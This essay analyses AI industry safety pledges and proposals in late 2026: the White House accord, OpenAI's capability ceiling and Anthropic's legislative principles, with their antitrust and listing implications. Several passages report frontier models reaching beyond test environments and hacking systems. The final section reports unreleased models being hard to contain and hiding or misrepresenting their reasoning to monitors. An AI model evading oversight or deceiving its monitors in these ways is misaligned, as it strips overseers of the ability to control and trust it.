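On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

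- staff who monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Three of the six had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, so the first layer includes preventing models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

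The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The outside auditor is the part of the accord closest to Amodei's first step, but an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the wording as well as one based at the company. The four layers also set no limit on speed. That may explain why Nvidia could sign so easily, since it sells chips to the other five and would lose sales if they built fewer data centres.

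### Two kinds of limit

In November the two companies made more specific proposals. On the 22nd, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a ceiling for capability, based partly on a measure called perplexity, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for n tokens, its loss is

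L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when their loss reached about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. Under Pachocki's proposal, no laboratory would cross a first limit until it had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

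Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, with new safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with two objections. The first was that each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. A shared test could solve that, although a developer might then train on it. The second, which is harder to answer, was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, so a ceiling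 on perplexity would have treated them the same. But Anthropic's capability index scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5, and that difference arose entirely after pretraining.

Amodei's proposal, which also appeared on 30 November, is for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he names five principles for one:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- they must test the models and submit to audits;
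- they must accept embedded evaluators;
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the law must provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

Amodei had already asked in June for compulsory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the speed limits are new. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he adds that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection from lawsuits would be unlikely to propose the second condition.

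### Promises, actions and legal force

| Measure | Whose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause in frontier training** | OpenAI | carried out in the late summer |
| **Safety requirements that could slow releases** | OpenAI | adopted, according to a spokesperson |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic | at work |
| **Next model's pretraining moved from November to January** | Anthropic | announced |
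| **14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones** | Anthropic | announced |
| **Four layers of control** | six signatories of the accord | promised, with no penalty |
| **Ceiling on capability** | OpenAI | proposed to other developers |
| **Five principles** | Anthropic | proposed to legislators |

The dates of OpenAI's pause are unclear. Heath reported it in August, but Altman and Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". There may have been two pauses.

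Anthropic is delaying pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The delay comes early, when changing course is still easy, but it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. The 14-day wait allows more time for scrutiny before internal use, which lasted only a day for Mythos Preview. If a new frontier model arrives every two or three months, 14 days is about a sixth to a quarter of the time in which each model could help build the next.

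No statute directly requires any measure in the table, but some could become legally binding. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its published safety framework, for example, skipping the wait would violate California's law until the company changed the text. Companies could therefore bind themselves to their pledges, at least in part, without waiting for Congress.

### Share listings and investors

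Anthropic asked for a slowdown while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that it had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. That is roughly what the American economy produces in a year, so to capture even a small part of it, the company would need AI to take over a great deal of human work. By late November, Anthropic's shares were trading on the Nasdaq.

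OpenAI has been preparing for a listing too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company might seek a valuation of up to $1 trillion. The following month, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing capacity. That averages $175 billion a year, or about $20 billion every six weeks. During a pause in training, OpenAI can use much of this capacity to serve customers, but it has to pay for all of it whether or not it has a better model to sell.

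A listing does not oblige Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors to put profit first. Both companies are public benefit corporations, and under Delaware law courts accept almost any balance between profit and public purpose that sensible directors might choose, as long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. The directors could therefore delay a model for safety even if that loses money. They could also release it early, because members of the public cannot sue over the balance. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

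Securities law encourages openness. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business in its filings. If it warns that it may hold back models for safety, investors who then buy shares will struggle to claim later that it misled them about delays. If it exaggerates its precautions, investors can sue. These rules protect investors from surprises, so a company can also satisfy them by disclosing that it intends to move fast.

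The stronger pressure from a listing is probably informal. Managers and employees own shares and see the price every day. If OpenAI's Foundation stopped a release, it would see investors' reaction in the public share price within minutes.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can use commercial pressure to spread responsible practices, which he calls the race to the top. In his account, a company known for a responsible practice attracts recruits who care about it, and sometimes customers and favourable press. Rivals then copy the practice to avoid losing them. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

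The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can advance or set back a frontier laboratory, and they can choose among several employers. In the worked example, it increases a careless company's losses other than damages. However, Amodei gives no figures, and he hears mainly from people who accepted his offers. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

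The events of autumn 2026 give the theory mixed support. OpenAI paused training in August, and Pachocki called for a slowdown six days before Amodei did, so OpenAI was not following Anthropic. Both companies seem to have reacted to the same incident. Anthropic moved first on embedded evaluators, but the essay by Altman and Brockman names no outside body as a verifier. In the best example of one company matching the other, Anthropic followed OpenAI, publishing its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its perplexity scores on 22 November.

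The main objection is that Anthropic also speeds up the field. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates everyone. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore drawing rivals into two races, one on safety and one on speed. If its safety practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, rivals who copy both its practices and its speed gain little protection. He notes that even by Amodei's account, a company in second place can set an example.

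The disagreement depends on how much safer Anthropic has made other companies and how much sooner dangerous models will arrive because of Anthropic, and nobody has measured either. OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, which is one piece of evidence that Anthropic speeds up development. A company that believed in the race to the top but wanted to limit that harm could stay slightly behind the frontier and compete on safety. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent. Anthropic has chosen to lead, which is also the more profitable choice.

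### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf argues that new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation matters because it changes which direction is profitable. He thinks taking Amodei's warnings seriously means no longer trusting him with so much power.

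This criticism applies strongly to the White House accord, under which the companies promise good behaviour and the president tells them to supervise themselves. It applies less to Amodei's programme, because he asks the government to require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. But a company that helps write the law can still shape it in its own favour, and few legislators have the technical staff to notice.

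Some critics think safety rules would protect the companies that already lead, because compliance has fixed costs. A team of evaluators costing $20 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. Rules that apply only to frontier models avoid most of this problem, because a company that small could not afford to train one. They would still burden a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

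The form of the limit matters more because it affects who stays ahead. A fixed ceiling stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, while a proportional slowdown for all companies preserves the leader's advantage. OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, proposed a ceiling. Anthropic proposed speed limits, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Each company proposed the kind of rule that suits its position. Kaplan's technical case against the ceiling may still be right, but legislators should want to hear it from someone who works for neither company.

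### Competition law

Signing an agreement is the obvious way for leading companies to slow down together, but it could violate antitrust law. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, and a joint promise to delay new models looks much like such an agreement. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

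Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public, because Congress had already decided otherwise. The argument that competition causes a race to the bottom in AI safety is similar to the society's.

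Antitrust law has a sensible purpose here, because companies that agreed to stop improving their products could also save a lot on chips and keep prices high. Outsiders could not easily tell such a cartel from a sincere safety pact. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Companies still have several lawful options. Each may slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow, as Anthropic has with its six-week delay. They may share information about accidents and develop common tests, which courts judge more leniently because this cooperation can improve products. They may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all. The government could go further by using the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against competition claims when they make voluntary agreements that officials sponsor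 and supervise. The White House accord alone offers no such protection, because a president's signature doesn't suspend the Sherman Act.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

Some employees doubted that their companies would hold back when necessary. On 24 November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were much more powerful than the public ones. An unreleased version of Claude had been used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were also behind the attack on Hugging Face. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a misleading version of it.

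Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Still others discussed keeping future frontier models inside the company permanently. Several said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with these debates, a large number for such a story, but they are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Worried people are also more likely to speak to a reporter. Public statements by senior staff make the account more believable. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Pachocki had described the same trouble with monitoring.

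OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delay in pretraining. Neither company denied in its reply that the stronger models existed or that staff were afraid of them.

The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", the danger the AI Futures Project described in June. Anthropic's wait stops the company from using a new model to build its successor, but only for 14 days.
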